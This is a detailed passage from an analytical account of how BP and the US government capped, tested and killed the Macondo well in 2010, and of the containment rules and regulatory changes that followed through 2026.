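BP rehearsed the entire installation on land. Its crews also practiced unbolting a flange on the sea floor, using the piece of riser they had cut off in June and left there. Lynch told commission staff that his team had examined each bolt to determine what shape of tool and how much force would turn it. Schempf reported that this preparation took considerable time on top of building the stack.

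The new bolts needed a torque of about 17,000 foot-pounds, and BP's engineers recommended adding 5 to 10 percent because they were unsure how well the lubricant would work under water. They also calculated what would happen if five or fewer bolts held the flange. Magnets would keep the nuts in place while the crew lowered the spool, and the remotely operated vehicles carried spare bolts.

After the cofferdam, BP also planned for hydrates during the installation. It would grease the sealing surfaces, have a vehicle spray hydrate inhibitor around the joint, and inject more inhibitor into the stack as it went down.

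BP also prepared a way to resume collecting oil if any step failed. The US Department of Energy's *Top Hat Contingency Story Board* (2010), dated 4 July, matches a different top hat or fitting to each step.

| Point at which the work might stop | Fallback |
|---|---|
| None of the bolts would come out, or the crew had to put them back | Top hat 10 over the old flange |
| Only some bolts came out, or the flange stuck | An adapter ring, then top hat 10 |
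| The flange was off but the spool would not land | A different adapter ring, then top hat 10 |
| The spool was in place but the stack was not | Top hat 8 on the spool |
| The stack was latched on | Top hat 7 on the stack, or a direct connection to the ship |

BP had made no comparable plan for the cofferdam. If the capping stack installation had gone wrong, the crew would have lost some days of oil collection, but it would not have had to design a new device while the well was still leaking.

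### Permission to install, but not to close

At the end of June or in early July, Tom Hunter, Chu's deputy for the response, and James Dupree of BP went to Washington to present the capping stack as the preferred option. Their audience included Chu, Salazar, Homeland Security Secretary Janet Napolitano, White House energy adviser Carol Browner, and the heads of the Environmental Protection Agency and NOAA. The group approved the plan. The next day Chu and Hunter briefed President Obama, who also approved it.

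Officials approved the detailed installation procedure on 4 July. In a letter of 8 July, Allen then required BP to get his permission at each key point. On 9 July the laboratories concluded in their review that BP had dealt with the critical concerns about the assembly, and they supported installing it. Allen gave permission to install the stack the same day, after consulting Chu and other government scientists, but BP needed separate approval to close it.

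Separating the decision to install the stack from the decision to close it made sense because the two operations had different risks. A failed installation would lose time, let more oil into the sea and perhaps damage equipment, but BP had a fallback for each stage. Closing the stack could cause an underground blowout. Separating the decisions also let the work overlap. The government's Well Integrity Team presented its report on the rock around the well on 12 July, the day the stack reached the sea floor.

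By 4 July the stack had been tested and was on its ship, and the flex joint was straight. Installation did not begin until 10 July, apparently in part because the government was still studying the danger of closing the well. Even with BP's ships collecting up to 25,000 barrels a day, a six-day delay would have let about 170,000 barrels into the Gulf. At most this much oil was spilled because of the government's caution, since BP was also still answering the laboratories' questions about the equipment.

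There was less reason to delay installing the stack than to delay closing it, since an open stack would not have raised the pressure in the well much. The strongest reason to finish the analysis before installation was that BP would be unable to collect oil through the top hat while replacing it with the stack, and wanted to keep that period short.

### Letting the oil run

BP could not unbolt the stub with the top hat over it. Allen said oil would flow unabated from the top of the well for three to four days while the crew changed the caps (Bend Bulletin, *Installation of new well cap could start today, BP says*, 2010).

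At the earlier briefing where he described the new cap, he said BP would first raise its collection capacity to 53,000 barrels a day with the top hat in place, and officials would then decide whether to replace it. In the statement reposted by eNews Park Forest, he instead approved installing the stack and connecting the Helix Producer at the same time. BP's *National Incident Commander approves plan to replace MC252 well cap* gave the forecast of good weather as the reason for starting that weekend and estimated that the work would take four to seven days.

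The top hat had been collecting about 15,000 barrels a day. It was off the well for five days before the flow stopped, so about 75,000 more barrels escaped, or 1.5 percent of the whole spill. With only the top hat and the Q4000 working, about 28,000 barrels a day would have kept escaping, so a cap that stopped the leak would make up for the extra oil spilled in less than three days. If the Helix Producer had also been collecting 20,000 barrels a day, making up for it would have taken nine or ten days. A relief well was still weeks from sealing the Macondo well, so replacing the top hat was worth the risk in either case.

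The installation had six main steps:

1. At about 12:40 p.m. on 10 July, the Discoverer Enterprise lifted off the top hat and moved away. A vehicle put a wand into the open riser to spray dispersant into the oil, according to BP's *Sealing cap installation update* (2010).
2. Vehicles removed two plugs and all six bolts from the flange.
3. On 11 July a tool lowered over the stub pulled it off, exposing the lower half of the flange.
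4. The crew checked for drill pipe sticking up through the opening, since pipe in the wrong position could have kept the spool from landing. BP senior vice president Kent Wells, in *Kent Wells Technical Update*, had a plan for this: strap the pipes together, slide the spool down over them, and then remove the strap.
5. The crew lowered the transition spool and bolted it to the flange. BP had assigned this job to a different ship, the Boa Deep C.
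6. On 12 July the Discoverer Inspiration landed the capping stack on the spool. BP locked it down at around 7 p.m., as Amico, in *Oil spill update day 84 the cap comes down*, reported for PBS.

The work took a little over two days, about half BP's shortest estimate. Doug Suttles called it the best operation of the whole effort to control the well.

The Q4000 kept burning oil throughout. BP collected or burned about 15,200 barrels on 10 July, when the top hat was in place for only half the day, according to ENEWSPF's *Subsea Source Control and Containment*. The new equipment also slowed the leak slightly, because the oil had to travel further and through narrower passages. In the government models that Ratzel presented, the reduction was about 4 percent, which roughly canceled the increase from cutting off the riser in June. Officials had feared that increase would be much larger.

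## Closing the well and deciding to keep it closed

BP closed the capping stack on the afternoon of 15 July, and oil stopped flowing into the Gulf. But the pressure in the well was lower than BP's model had predicted, and that evening the government's science advisors agreed that oil was leaking underground and that BP should reopen the stack. The well turned out to be intact, and the government had time to find this out because it had already decided how long the well could stay closed at each pressure.

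### How much oil could safely leak

Closing the stack would either stop the spill or cause an underground blowout from a reservoir of about 110 million barrels. According to Eos' *The Deepwater Horizon Disaster and Modeling Under Pressure* (2020), Paul Hsieh, a US Geological Survey hydrologist who worked on the closure, later estimated that such a blowout could have released up to four times as much oil as the spill already had. That would be about 20 million barrels. Some scientists feared that the sediment would liquefy and the wellhead would disappear into it, the Jackson School of Geosciences reports.

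The rock around the well would crack easily. Hickman and colleagues, most of whom served on the government's Well Integrity Team, found that the fluid pressure in the rock along much of the well was already within about 600 psi of the pressure that would fracture it. They expected a crack to start nearly 9,000 feet below sea level, just under the bottom of the 18-inch casing. Oil could get there if the rupture disks in the 16-inch casing had failed, as BP suspected after the top kill. In earlier accidents, including a blowout off Santa Barbara, California, in 1969, oil had come up through the sea floor some distance from the well.

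The team assumed that the disks had failed and estimated how much oil would have to pass through them before any reached the sea. In a report of 12 July, it put the total at about 100,000 barrels. BP at first preferred a higher figure but later accepted this one, according to staff of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill.

The team also concluded that the cracks would close again if BP reopened the stack soon enough, and the industry experts it consulted agreed. Both groups worried most about oil rising between the steel casings and the rock, because that path might stay open. The government therefore set a limit of 20,000 barrels for the test, a fifth of the amount the team thought would reach the sea floor.

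Closing the well could also burst disks or casings that were still intact. BP and the government thought the pressure at the wellhead could reach 8,900 psi. One industry executive warned the advisors against going above about 6,300 psi, the pressure recorded during the top kill. But they expected a sound well to exceed 7,500 psi, so following his advice would have ruled out a full test.

### The rule for the test

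Admiral Allen described the closure as a "well integrity test". He said it would help determine whether BP could close the well for a while, for example during a hurricane, before the relief wells were ready.

In a sealed well, the pressure at the top rises until it balances the pressure in the reservoir. A leak would keep it lower, but so would a large loss of reservoir pressure during the spill. The Well Integrity Team combined the pressure expected from BP's reservoir model with the 20,000-barrel limit to produce a simple rule, which BP and the government both accepted.

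| Pressure at the wellhead | Interpretation | Longest time closed | Leak that would reach 20,000 barrels in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 6,000 psi | Major damage likely | 6 hours | 80,000 barrels a day |
| 6,000–7,500 psi | Medium-sized leak, or a depleted reservoir | 24 hours | 20,000 barrels a day |
| Above 7,500 psi | Leak unlikely | 48 hours | 10,000 barrels a day |

The simple arithmetic in the last column shows that the time limits were cautious. The well was producing about 53,000 barrels a day, so even if all of it had leaked into the rock for six hours, only about 13,000 barrels would have escaped. In the middle range, the well could stay closed for a day, which would exceed the limit only if more than a third of its flow was leaking.

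### Two delays

Allen authorized the test on 12 July. The next day, about two hours before it was due to start, he and Energy Secretary Chu met the science advisors, BP and other oil companies. The advisors had asked the companies to look for risks, and Exxon and Shell raised concerns about the well's integrity that neither BP nor the government had considered. Paul Tooms, BP's vice president of engineering, recalled that Exxon in particular questioned whether the test was wise. At Chu's request, Allen postponed the test by 24 hours.

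Government scientists spent the night consulting more experts from industry and universities. By 10 a.m. on 14 July the experts had reassured them that the risks were manageable, and Allen authorized the test again. Two of BP's ships were still collecting oil but could not take all of it, so thousands more barrels flowed into the Gulf during the extra day. The delay was reasonable, because the objection was new and the test could have caused permanent damage. But the government could have avoided it by asking Exxon and Shell about the risks a few days earlier, while BP was still preparing to install the stack.

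BP began closing the well on 14 July. It shut off the lines to the collection ships and closed the stack's middle ram, which sent all the oil through the stack's two side outlets. The connector on one of the outlets then leaked, and replacing it took until the next day. On 15 July BP closed the last open valve in steps, pausing ten minutes between turns. The flow stopped at about 2:24 p.m., according to the timeline agreed for trial in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana.

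### The evening of 15 July

Within a few hours, the pressure had reached about 6,600 psi, which was in the middle range. It was rising only slowly and was not going to reach 7,500 psi. "My first reaction was … now what do we do?" Peter Flemings, a geoscientist on the Well Integrity Team, told the Jackson School.

Late that afternoon, the science advisors met with Chu and Interior Secretary Salazar. A member of the Well Integrity Team reported that, by his original model, the pressure indicated a leak of about 3,500 barrels a day. Richard Garwin, who had opposed the test from the start, argued most strongly for reopening the well. He wanted BP to stop the test immediately and wondered whether it was already too late. He thought BP should keep collecting oil at the surface and quickly develop a sea-floor system to separate and store the oil if a hurricane drove the ships away. Others doubted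 that the monitoring would detect a leak.

Commission staff found that nobody in the discussion appears to have argued for keeping the well closed. After an hour and a half, the advisors agreed that the Coast Guard should order BP to reopen it.

Hickman and colleagues describe the government's position more mildly, saying that officials planned to reopen the well after 24 hours unless further analysis showed that it was sound. The two accounts are consistent if the advisors wanted to reopen the well at once and the officials who made the decision let it stay closed until the next day.

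When BP heard which way the advisors were leaning, Doug Suttles, its chief operating officer for exploration and production, called Lars Herbst, the regional director of the Minerals Management Service, who had not been at the meeting. Herbst examined the pressure data and agreed with BP that the well should stay closed overnight. BP then cited his support in making its case to the government. Herbst's agency had mostly only checked BP's procedures for hazards, but this time he gave an opinion on the main technical question, and his answer was better than the advisors'.

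Allen, Chu, Salazar, Marcia McNutt of the US Geological Survey and White House adviser Carol Browner discussed the decision several times that evening. Admiral Kevin Cook, Allen's representative in Houston, made the argument that prevailed. He reminded the others that BP and the government had considered a reading like this before the test. They had agreed that in that case the well could stay closed for 24 hours, and that they would consult each other before reopening it. One participant recalled that the group generally thought the data supported reopening the well, but that the rule allowed them to wait until morning.

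### How long a leak could have continued

The table shows how long different leaks would have taken to reach the two volumes that the government had used to plan the test.

| Leak, barrels a day | Time to 20,000 barrels | Time to 100,000 barrels |
|---|---|---|
| 3,500, the suspected leak | 5.7 days | 29 days |
| 20,000 | 1 day | 5 days |
| 53,000, the well's whole flow | 9 hours | 1.9 days |

A suspected leak of 3,500 barrels a day would have used less than a fifth of the 20,000-barrel allowance in 24 hours. The team estimated that 100,000 barrels would have to leak before oil reached the sea floor. At the suspected rate, oil could have reached it within a day only if that estimate was nearly 30 times too high. The leak might have grown as oil wore the holes wider, but even the well's whole flow would have taken almost two days to reach 100,000 barrels.

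The advisors had focused on whether the well was leaking, but the rule already allowed for a leak and limited how long it could last. Garwin's fear that it was already too late was therefore hard to justify based on the government's own figures.

His caution made more sense if those figures were unreliable. According to Schempf, Allen and BP's Kent Wells acknowledged that reopening the well might have meant letting oil flow freely for three or four days before the ships could collect it again. At 53,000 barrels a day, that comes to 160,000 to 210,000 barrels. An underground blowout of 20 million barrels would have been about 100 times as large, so a 1 percent chance of causing one would have roughly canceled out the benefit of keeping the well closed. Garwin's case depended on how far he trusted the estimate of 100,000 barrels and the prediction that cracks would close again, neither of which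 anyone had tested at Macondo.

Reopening the well may also have been less harmful than Allen and Wells suggested. While BP was replacing the leaking connector on 15 July, two of its ships briefly resumed collecting oil.

### A model built overnight

Steve Hickman of the US Geological Survey was at BP's offices in Houston as the pressure readings came in. BP had restricted access to them because they could affect its share price. Hickman photographed the pressure curve with his phone and sent the picture to Hsieh in Menlo Park, California.

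Hsieh specialized in groundwater and had never built a model of an oil well. But oil and water move through porous rock in much the same way, so he used MODFLOW, a program that the US Geological Survey had developed for groundwater. The basic equation for oil is:

∂²*p*/∂*x*² + ∂²*p*/∂*y*² = (*φμc* / *k*) × ∂*p*/∂*t*

Here *p* is the pressure at a point in the reservoir, *x* and *y* are horizontal distances, *t* is time, *φ* is the share of the rock that is open space, *μ* is the viscosity of the oil, *c* is the compressibility of the rock and fluids, and *k* measures how easily oil flows through the rock. The equation describes how pressure evens out across the reservoir, which happens quickly if oil flows easily through the rock, and slowly if the oil is viscous or the rock and fluids are very compressible.

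Hsieh had to find out whether a well with no leak could produce the curve in the photograph. His model worked in four steps:

1. It represented the reservoir as a square block of rock with sealed sides and the well at its center. BP had supplied the volume of oil and the properties of the rock.
2. It let 55,000 barrels a day flow out for 86 days.
3. It cut the flow to zero in six equal steps, to imitate the closing of the stack.
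4. It calculated how the pressure would recover over the next six hours if nothing leaked.

He pasted the photograph into a spreadsheet, laid his own curve over it and adjusted the model until the two matched. According to Eos, he ran the model three times, once in the oil industry's units, once in metric units and once with different code, because he remembered a Mars mission that had failed when engineers did not convert their units. With no leak in the model, the simulated pressure was close to 6,600 psi.

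The pressure could be that low because the reservoir had lost more pressure than BP had expected. Accounts differ on why the prediction of at least 7,500 psi was wrong. Commission staff blamed an incomplete understanding of the reservoir's shape and readings from an inaccurate gauge at the bottom of the old blowout preventer. Hsieh told Eos that the biggest factor was water. BP had estimated from seismic surveys that the rock around the oil held four times as much water as there was oil, which would have pushed into the reservoir and kept its pressure up. When Hsieh set the effect of the water to zero, the low reading made sense. The sealed sides of his model had the same effect as removing the water. All these errors could have contributed to the wrong prediction.

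The result also depended on a realistic estimate of the flow rate. At 55,000 barrels a day for 86 days, the well would have lost 4.7 million barrels. At 5,000 barrels a day, the official figure for most of May, the total would have been 430,000. A reservoir loses pressure roughly in proportion to the oil taken out, so the lower figure would have implied less than a tenth of the pressure loss. A reading of 6,600 psi would then have looked like strong evidence of a leak.

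### The meeting on 16 July

BP and Hsieh presented their analyses to the government the next morning. BP argued that the well was sound and the reservoir was more depleted than expected. Hsieh's model supported this explanation. He presented by conference call. Nobody asked a question when he finished, and he told Eos that he "didn't know what happened."

The government decided to keep the well closed and to review the decision every six hours. Participants disagreed about whether BP or Hsieh had been more persuasive. Cook later said the model "provided the confidence for the government team to keep the cap and stack closed", according to Service to America Medals' *Paul A. Hsieh*, a page about an award Hsieh won for this work.

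Hsieh (2011), in *Application of MODFLOW for oil reservoir simulation during the Deepwater Horizon Crisis*, claimed only that "a reasonable scenario" without a leak could explain the pressure. A small leak could also have explained it, so the model did not prove that the well was sound. Nor was the model fully independent of BP, which had supplied most of the data. But the flow rate came from the government's scientists, and Hsieh did the calculation himself, so the officials did not have to rely on BP's word alone.

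### From a square to a channel

On the second day, the model stopped matching the well's pressure. It predicted a substantial rise, but the pressure was rising only slowly. This renewed the fear of a leak, because a leak would have slowed the rise.

After going back over BP's data, Flemings concluded that a square block was too simple a model of the reservoir. The sand had settled in channels on an ancient sea floor, so the reservoir was long and narrow.

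The reservoir's shape made little difference on the first night because the pressure in the first six hours depended on rock close to the well. After that, oil from farther away had to refill the depleted area. In a long channel, much of that oil is far from the well and can approach from only two directions, so the pressure recovers more slowly.

Hsieh rebuilt the model as a channel 90 feet thick and updated it each day with new readings. *Computer Simulation of Reservoir Depletion and Oil Flow from the Macondo Well* (Hsieh, 2010) describes the final version. A computer program varied the channel's length and width, the position of the well, and how easily oil flowed through the rock and up the well to minimize the squared differences between the simulated and measured pressures. The typical error was 2.3 psi.

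| Stage | Simulated reservoir pressure at the well | Equivalent wellhead pressure if closed and full of oil |
|---|---|---|
| Before the blowout | 11,850 psi | 8,600 psi |
| Just before the closure | 9,400 psi | Not applicable: the well was flowing |
| After recovery | 10,300 psi | 7,050 psi |

The right-hand column is the pressure left after subtracting the weight of 13,000 feet of oil at 0.25 psi per foot, the figure BP used. Even in a sound well, the pressure stayed below 7,500 psi because the reservoir had permanently lost about 1,550 psi.

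The small error is not conclusive, because a model with several adjustable numbers can match a curve for the wrong reasons. The new shape is more convincing because it also fit what geologists knew about the Gulf, and because the model kept matching the readings until BP began pumping mud on 3 August.

The stack's two pressure sensors were supposed to be accurate to within 2 psi, but their readings differed by about 100 psi throughout the test. Hsieh used the higher one. The difference did not affect the decision, since both readings were well inside the middle range and showed the same slow rise. But if the pressure had been close to 6,000 or 7,500 psi, the two readings could have led to different time limits.

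### Whether the decision was good or lucky

The decision to keep the well closed on the night of 15 July was sound given the evidence at the time. By the government's estimates, a day's leak would have been far too small to reach the sea floor, and BP could reopen the stack if the evidence got worse. Waiting also gave scientists time to learn which explanation was right.

The decision to go beyond 24 hours was harder to justify. It exceeded the limit agreed for the middle range, and it relied on BP's explanation and a model that one man had built overnight and nobody had checked. But the suspected leak would have taken more than five days to use up the allowance, so the government could keep monitoring for another day or two without exceeding it.

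Luck played a part in how the government reached these decisions. It had no arrangement for getting the pressure data to the person best able to analyze them, and relied on a colleague with a phone to send them. The government had adopted its rule only days earlier, yet the advisors did not apply it until Cook brought it up. The rule's upper threshold was based on a prediction that turned out to be wrong, although the middle range allowed for that possibility.

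The officials might also have decided to reopen the well if Hsieh had started with a more realistic model or a slower computer. If the second day's mismatch had appeared on the first night, they would have had a model that seemed to confirm a leak. The well turned out to be sound, but that doesn't show that the advisors' estimate of the risk was unreasonable. Their argument for acting that evening was weaker, since they still had days to investigate.

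### Looking for a leak

The government required several kinds of monitoring, so that it would not have to rely on pressure alone:

- **Seismic surveys** used sound waves to produce pictures of the rock. A ship recorded one line two days before the closure and 28 more afterward, up to four a day. Scientists compared them for signs of oil or gas collecting in sand or rising toward the sea floor.
- **Sonar** on three NOAA ships searched the water for gas bubbles over an area of several kilometers.
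- **Remotely operated vehicles** watched the wellhead and the sea floor around it. Schempf reported that BP used six of them.
- **Sensors clamped to the well** listened for fluid moving behind the casing or for breaking steel and cement.

Hickman and colleagues calculated that the seismic surveys would detect a pool of oil near the bottom of the 18-inch casing once it held between 6,000 and 14,000 barrels, depending on its shape and contents. A leak of 3,500 barrels a day would have reached 14,000 barrels in four days, and scientists usually needed another day to process the data, so they would probably have found the leak shortly before it reached the 20,000-barrel limit. This answers some of the advisors' doubts about monitoring, but only for oil that collected in the sand layer where the team expected it.

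The surveys found no sign of oil. Each day without one reduced the size of the largest leak that could have gone unnoticed. By the 11th day, that was about 1,300 barrels a day.

There were two false alarms. On 18 July monitors found methane seeping from the sea floor some distance from the well, but by the next day scientists had determined that it was natural. Earlier surveys had found natural gas seeps in the area, the closest about 4 kilometers away. Sonar also picked up bubbles from the wellhead, and underwater vehicles traced them to a small leak at a metal seal, which the scientists judged harmless.

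From 17 July, Allen extended the test by 24 hours at a time. On 22 July Tropical Storm Bonnie forced some of the monitoring ships to leave, but Allen kept the well closed on Chu's advice. A week earlier, Chu's advisors had wanted the well reopened even with all the ships in place.

### The static kill

The capping stack was now the only thing holding back the oil. On 19 July BP proposed a static kill, which meant pumping heavy mud into the closed well. The oil was no longer flowing, so BP could pump far more slowly than in the top kill.

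If the rock has a weak layer above the oil, mud pumped in from the top of the well can escape into that layer and never reach the bottom. Tyagi and colleagues noted that at Macondo the known weak layer was below the oil, so the mud could push the oil down ahead of it and fill the well.

BP first had to line and cement the latest section of the relief well, which was only a few feet to the side of the Macondo well. Without this, there would have been an open hole close to a part of the Macondo well that might have been damaged. The storm interrupted this work and debris in the hole slowed it further, so the crew did not finish until 2 August.

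The main danger was the extra pressure on the casings. Officials approved the procedure on 27 July, on condition that BP stop if the pressure at the wellhead exceeded 8,000 psi. The next day Pat Campbell, a vice president of the company that owned BP's contractor Wild Well Control, sent BP an unsolicited letter advising against the procedure. He argued that the well was only certain to withstand the pressure it was already holding, about 6,920 psi. Tooms told commission staff that Campbell had privately said he was only trying to protect his company from liability, but the staff could not confirm this with anyone outside BP.

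Robert Grace, another well-control specialist, disagreed and put the chance of success "as close to 100 percent" as anything in the oilfield. The result with the mud supported Grace. BP started with a test injection on 3 August, and the pressure rose by only about 35 psi before it began to fall. That rise was about 3 percent of the roughly 1,100 psi between the well's pressure and the limit. By 11 p.m. the mud was holding the oil down.

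Allen approved the next step, pumping in cement, on the evening of 4 August, and BP finished it the next day. Pressure tests on 6 and 7 August showed that the cement was holding.

Tyagi and colleagues thought that the mud was sensible but that BP should have waited before pumping cement. Nobody knew whether the oil had come up inside the production casing or around it, so nobody could tell where the cement would end up. The cement would probably trap the drill pipe in the well, and it would prevent engineers from lowering instruments to check whether the annulus was sealed. Cement with fine cracks could also have let oil and gas through while blocking any further mud.

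Critics would have preferred a denser mud, heavy enough to hold the oil even without the capping stack, and a removable plug near the top of the well. BP could then have replaced the old blowout preventer and cemented the well later with better information. The successful tests do not refute this criticism, because a risky method can still work. BP had a reason to hurry, because it was hurricane season and a permanent seal would not need ships to look after it. But mud and a plug would have given much of the same protection for the few weeks until the relief well was ready.

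### The relief well

The cement pumped in from the top had sealed the well against flow into the sea. A 48-hour test on 19–21 August confirmed this, as the pressure at the wellhead was close to that of the surrounding water. It was still unclear whether the annulus was sealed near the reservoir, so BP continued with the relief well.

BP first replaced the damaged equipment on the sea floor. The Discoverer Enterprise removed the capping stack on 2 September, and the Q4000 lifted off the old blowout preventer over the next two days. The rig that had been drilling the backup relief well then put its own blowout preventer on the wellhead. Tyagi and colleagues pointed out that the well had no second barrier besides the cement during the exchange.

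The first relief well, drilled by the Development Driller III, reached the Macondo well's annulus on 16 September at a drilled depth of 17,977 feet. The rig pumped in cement the next day, and on 19 September Allen declared the Macondo well "effectively dead". BP finished plugging and abandoning it on 8 November.

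## Equipment and rules put in place for the next blowout

Before drilling a deepwater well in US waters, an oil company must now show that it could get a capping stack to the well. BP latched its stack onto the Macondo well on day 83 of the spill. In a 2012 exercise, an industry group latched one onto a simulated wellhead in less than five days. It is much less clear whether the government has become better at judging a company's repair plan.

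### What the investigators wanted

Staff of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill ended their draft paper with six lessons for the commissioners to consider:

- Operators should write detailed plans for stopping a blowout, for agencies and outside experts to review.
- The government should employ more petroleum engineers and agree in advance on how it would consult industry experts.
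- The government and the company should make an accurate flow estimate an early priority.
- Blowout preventers should have instruments that still provide information after a blowout.
- Engineers should consider, while designing a well, how someone would regain control of it. A BP contractor said this was not standard practice.
- Smaller companies should have to prove that they could handle a disaster of this size, for example through insurance or by joining a consortium.

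The last point reflected how much BP had spent. It was one of the world's largest companies and still needed 87 days.

The National Academies said less about the response because their committee's assignment excluded it. In the preface to *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council, 2012), the committee's chair welcomed the industry's new containment company. He also urged Congress and the administration to give the offshore safety regulator enough money and more freedom in hiring.

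### Shared capping stacks

Oil companies set up two nonprofit groups to keep containment equipment ready in the Gulf. Leading companies founded one of them, the Marine Well Containment Company (MWCC), which owns and maintains its own system. Miller's *The evolution and advancement of the capping stack* describes MWCC's capping stack as built for 15,000 psi. BP had tested its 2010 stack at 10,000 psi.

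The trade magazine E&P reported in 2013 that the Marine Well Containment Company (MWCC) had ten member companies and that investment in its system had passed $1 billion. Sharing the equipment makes sense because few companies would spend that much alone on something they might never use.

The second group, HWCG, began with 24 deepwater operators. It built its system around equipment that had worked at Macondo, including the Q4000 and the Helix Producer, and added two capping stacks with two rams each. By 2015 its ships could process 130,000 barrels of fluid a day, about twice the daily flow from the Macondo well.

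A company that loses control of a well calls on its consortium for the stack. The company also needs ships to carry and lower the stack, underwater vehicles to guide it, and tools to clear away debris. HWCG arranges much of this in advance through contracts with more than 30 service companies, and its members have agreed to help one another in an emergency.

### Drills at full scale

The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which took over offshore safety in 2011, tested both groups. Its director was James Watson, the former Federal On-Scene Coordinator.

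The first test began at 8:10 a.m. on 24 July 2012. MWCC's chief executive, Marty Massey, was in his office when he got a call saying that BSEE officials were already downstairs and wanted to see him about the capping stack.

Crews had to carry the 30-foot, 100-ton stack into the Gulf and lower it through about 7,000 feet of water, some 2,000 feet more than at Macondo. According to BSEE's *Deepwater Containment Drill Update, July 29, 2012* (2012), they latched it onto the simulated wellhead 4 days, 18 hours and 45 minutes after the start. The stack then passed a pressure test. The Oil & Gas Journal reported that Watson announced the end of the exercise on 30 July.

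The second test began on 30 April 2013 and involved Noble Energy, a much smaller company than BP. HWCG supplied a 20-foot, 73-ton stack, which also passed its pressure test. Maritime Professional's *Subsea Well Blowout Response Tested in GofM* (2013) reported the result on 8 May, so the exercise took at most eight days. HWCG says its tested time for capping a well is under seven days.

BSEE compared the 2012 result with the months it had taken to cap the well in 2010, but the drill left out much of what made Macondo difficult. No oil was flowing, and there was no broken riser to remove or leaning blowout preventer to build on. The drill was also a surprise only to the industry side. BSEE staff had been working since May to identify the equipment it would need, and MWCC trained often, with 20 exercises in 2012.

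The fairest comparison for the drill's five days is the 83 days BP took to latch its stack. BP spent most of the extra time designing and building equipment, trying other methods, and waiting because it and the government feared the well was damaged. A ready-made stack saves the design and construction time, but crews would still have to clear the wellhead, and officials would still have to decide whether closing the well was safe.

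A well like Macondo would flow for 15 days if crews took five days to bring a stack, a week to clear the wreckage and three days to close the well. By the government's flow estimates, about 900,000 barrels would escape in that time, less than a fifth of the 2010 total. Each extra week of work or argument would add more than 400,000 barrels. At trial, BP's opponents estimated that the job would take 24 days with a stack ready in advance, which seems plausible given the drills.

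### A condition of every deepwater permit

In 2010 the regulator issued notice 2010-N10, with guidelines on the containment resources it expected deepwater operators to have. In 2016 BSEE made containment equipment a formal requirement in its well control rule. The current requirement, in section 250.462 of the federal offshore regulations, applies to any well drilled from a floating rig or with a blowout preventer on the sea floor.

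An operator has to take these steps before it can get a drilling permit:

1. Assume that oil and gas have filled the whole well and that nothing restricts their flow.
2. Work out whether the well, as designed, could be fully closed without oil breaking through to the sea floor.
3. If it could be only partly closed, show how ships would collect the rest of the oil.
4. Show access to a capping stack and all the supporting equipment, including ships and underwater vehicles.
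5. Get the regulator's approval of this containment plan.

The operator must ask for a new evaluation if it changes the well's design or if its approved equipment goes out of service. Each stack's critical parts must be operated at least every 104 days and pressure-tested at least every 210 days. An independent third party must witness the pressure tests, along with BSEE if it is available.

These rules would have required BP to establish, before drilling, whether the casings and their rupture disks could withstand the pressure of a closed well full of oil, and where it would get a capping stack. They also require operators to plan for an unrestricted flow, whereas in 2010 BP chose its collection ships using flow estimates that were far too low.

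The second step is weak because an operator analyzes the well as designed. In July 2010 the main doubt was whether the explosion and its aftermath had damaged the Macondo well, which no calculation made before drilling could have settled. Officials would face the same question after another blowout.

The rule also sets no deadline for getting a stack to a well in the Gulf. For exploration wells in the Arctic, a stack must arrive within 24 hours and a collection system within seven days. A second rig there must be close enough to finish a relief well within 45 days. At Macondo, the relief well reached its target on day 149.

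### Looser rules and a merged regulator

The well control rule has changed with each administration. *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule*, from Harvard's Environmental & Energy Law Program, traces revisions in 2019 and 2023 and cites reports that BSEE had granted 1,700 waivers before the 2019 revision. That revision changed some containment requirements but still required access to a capping stack.

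In February 2026, BSEE proposed further changes in the Federal Register (2026). Operators would have 120 days instead of 90 to start investigating a failed blowout preventer. They would no longer have to send failure reports to BSEE if the agency had chosen a third party to collect them. They would also keep proof of their independent inspectors' qualifications on file instead of submitting it.

BSEE estimated that these changes would save the industry $434,412 over ten years, a trivial amount for companies that spend billions of dollars on a single project. The proposal could delay the discovery of problems with blowout preventers, but it would not change the requirement for a capping stack.

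On 3 August, the Department of the Interior (2026) announced a proposal to revise its Arctic requirements, including those for containment equipment and relief rigs, to give operators "clearer, more flexible compliance options". It announced no new time limits. Weakening the 24-hour or 45-day limits would relax the strictest readiness rules that the US adopted after Macondo.

The government has also reversed part of its 2010–11 reorganization, which had split MMS to separate the officials who leased drilling rights and collected revenue from those who enforced safety. On 10 July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order merging BSEE with the leasing bureau, BOEM, to form the Marine Minerals Administration. Revenue collection stayed separate, and all existing regulations remained in force.

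In the Department of the Interior's order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, Burgum argued that the disaster's root causes were mainly failures by companies, not the way MMS was organized. He also wrote that two bureaus had duplicated each other's management and support staff. In *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, Stevenson (2026) reported that former investigators had warned of problems for safety and environmental oversight.

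Two days before the order, senior Democrats had asked Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, to investigate the merger. *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026), an article republished by Rep. Jared Huffman's office, quotes a 2011 federal finding that combining leasing and safety had caused "internal tensions and a confusion of goals". The lead investigator of the presidential commission called the plan "exceedingly reckless". Walter Cruickshank, a former regulator, thought a well-designed agency could still focus on safety.

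Staffing probably matters more to the response to a blowout than the merger does, since splitting MMS did not by itself give the government more people who understood deepwater wells. The administration has proposed cutting the two bureaus' combined staff by 20 percent. Burgum told Congress that he wanted "more inspectors" and was centralizing support jobs such as communications and human resources.

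### Kaskida

BP is developing Kaskida, a Gulf oil field about 250 miles off Louisiana where the pressure is much higher than at Macondo. BOEM approved the development plan in March 2026. According to JPT's *BOEM Greenlights BP's 20,000-psi Kaskida Project in the Gulf of Mexico*, the project will cost $5 billion and should produce its first oil in 2029.

Environmental groups asked a federal appeals court to review the Trump administration's approval of BP's new ultra-deepwater drilling project in the Gulf. They argue that BP left out information the law requires, including proof that it will have the necessary containment equipment. Bloomberg Law's *BP's New Deepwater Gulf Oil Project Draws Environmental Suit* quotes their warning that a blowout could spill "4.5 million barrels of oil or more", which is close to the Macondo total. In Earthjustice's *Lawsuit Targets Trump Administration Approval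 of BP's New Ultra-Deepwater Drilling Project*, the groups' lawyers say BP underestimated the worst-case spill by at least half a million barrels.

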